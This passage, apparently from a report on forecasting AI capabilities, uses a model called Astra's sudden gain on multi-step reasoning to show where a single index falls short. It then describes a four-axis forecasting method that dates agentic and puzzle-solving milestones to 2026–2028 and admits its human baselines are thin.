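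On the index, Astra was only about 2 points above the trend. A forecaster who had followed the index closely would have been right about Astra's general level but at least a year late about this skill. The miss also shows that extending a skill's own trend can be inaccurate when one model makes a sudden gain. Astra did especially well on tasks that require multi-step reasoning, including the ARC-AGI puzzles.

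The four-axis extension handles such forecasts better than a single index can, because it places people on its axes and lets each ability change at its own rate. Its dates for agentic work and abstract puzzles, which fall between 2026 and 2028, assume that the best models continue at their recent pace on each axis, and the 95% intervals extend as late as 2035. The extension's weakest part is its data on people. Only a handful of measurements determine where the human tiers lie on the agentic axis, and the researchers say that better human baselines would narrow the date ranges most.
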